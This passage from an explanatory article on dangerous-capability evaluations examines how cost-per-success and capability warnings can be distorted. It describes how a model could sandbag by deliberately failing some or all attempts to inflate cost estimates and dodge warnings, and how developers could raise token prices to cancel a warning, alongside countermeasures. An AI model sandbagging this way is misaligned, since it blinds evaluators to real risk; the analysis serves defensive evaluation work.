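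Cost figures are especially easy to distort because a model can raise them by failing only some of its attempts. At 14 months in the worked example, four successes put the cost at $2,500. If the model had deliberately failed three of those four attempts at the same cost per attempt, the estimate would have been $10,000, far too high to trigger a spread warning. One success in 20 would look like ordinary unreliability. The capability warning is harder to avoid, since two successes are enough to trigger it, but a model that failed every attempt would avoid both warnings.

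OpenAI plans either to find a test that overcomes sandbagging or to assume a conservative upper bound on the model's capability. For cost, that means assuming a low price. An evaluator could, for example, estimate the cost of an attack from the model's success rate on similar work that is not dangerous, such as finding and fixing software faults. This would catch a model that sandbagged only on dangerous tasks, but not one that sandbagged on everything, and it could cause false alarms if the two kinds of work were less similar than they seemed. Splitting the warning into two stages doesn't solve the sandbagging problem, because both stages depend on the model performing at its full ability.

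Developers can distort the figures too. IT之家 reports that Kaplan warned developers could manipulate pretraining loss once it became a limit, and a price is even easier to change. In the worked example, a 25% increase in the token price at 14 months would have cancelled the spread warning. To prevent this, evaluators could calculate the cost from token counts and a reference price that the developer doesn't set, such as what independent hosts charge to run an open-weight model of similar size. Developers often keep the size of a closed model secret, so evaluators would have to estimate it, and any error would directly affect the cost per success.
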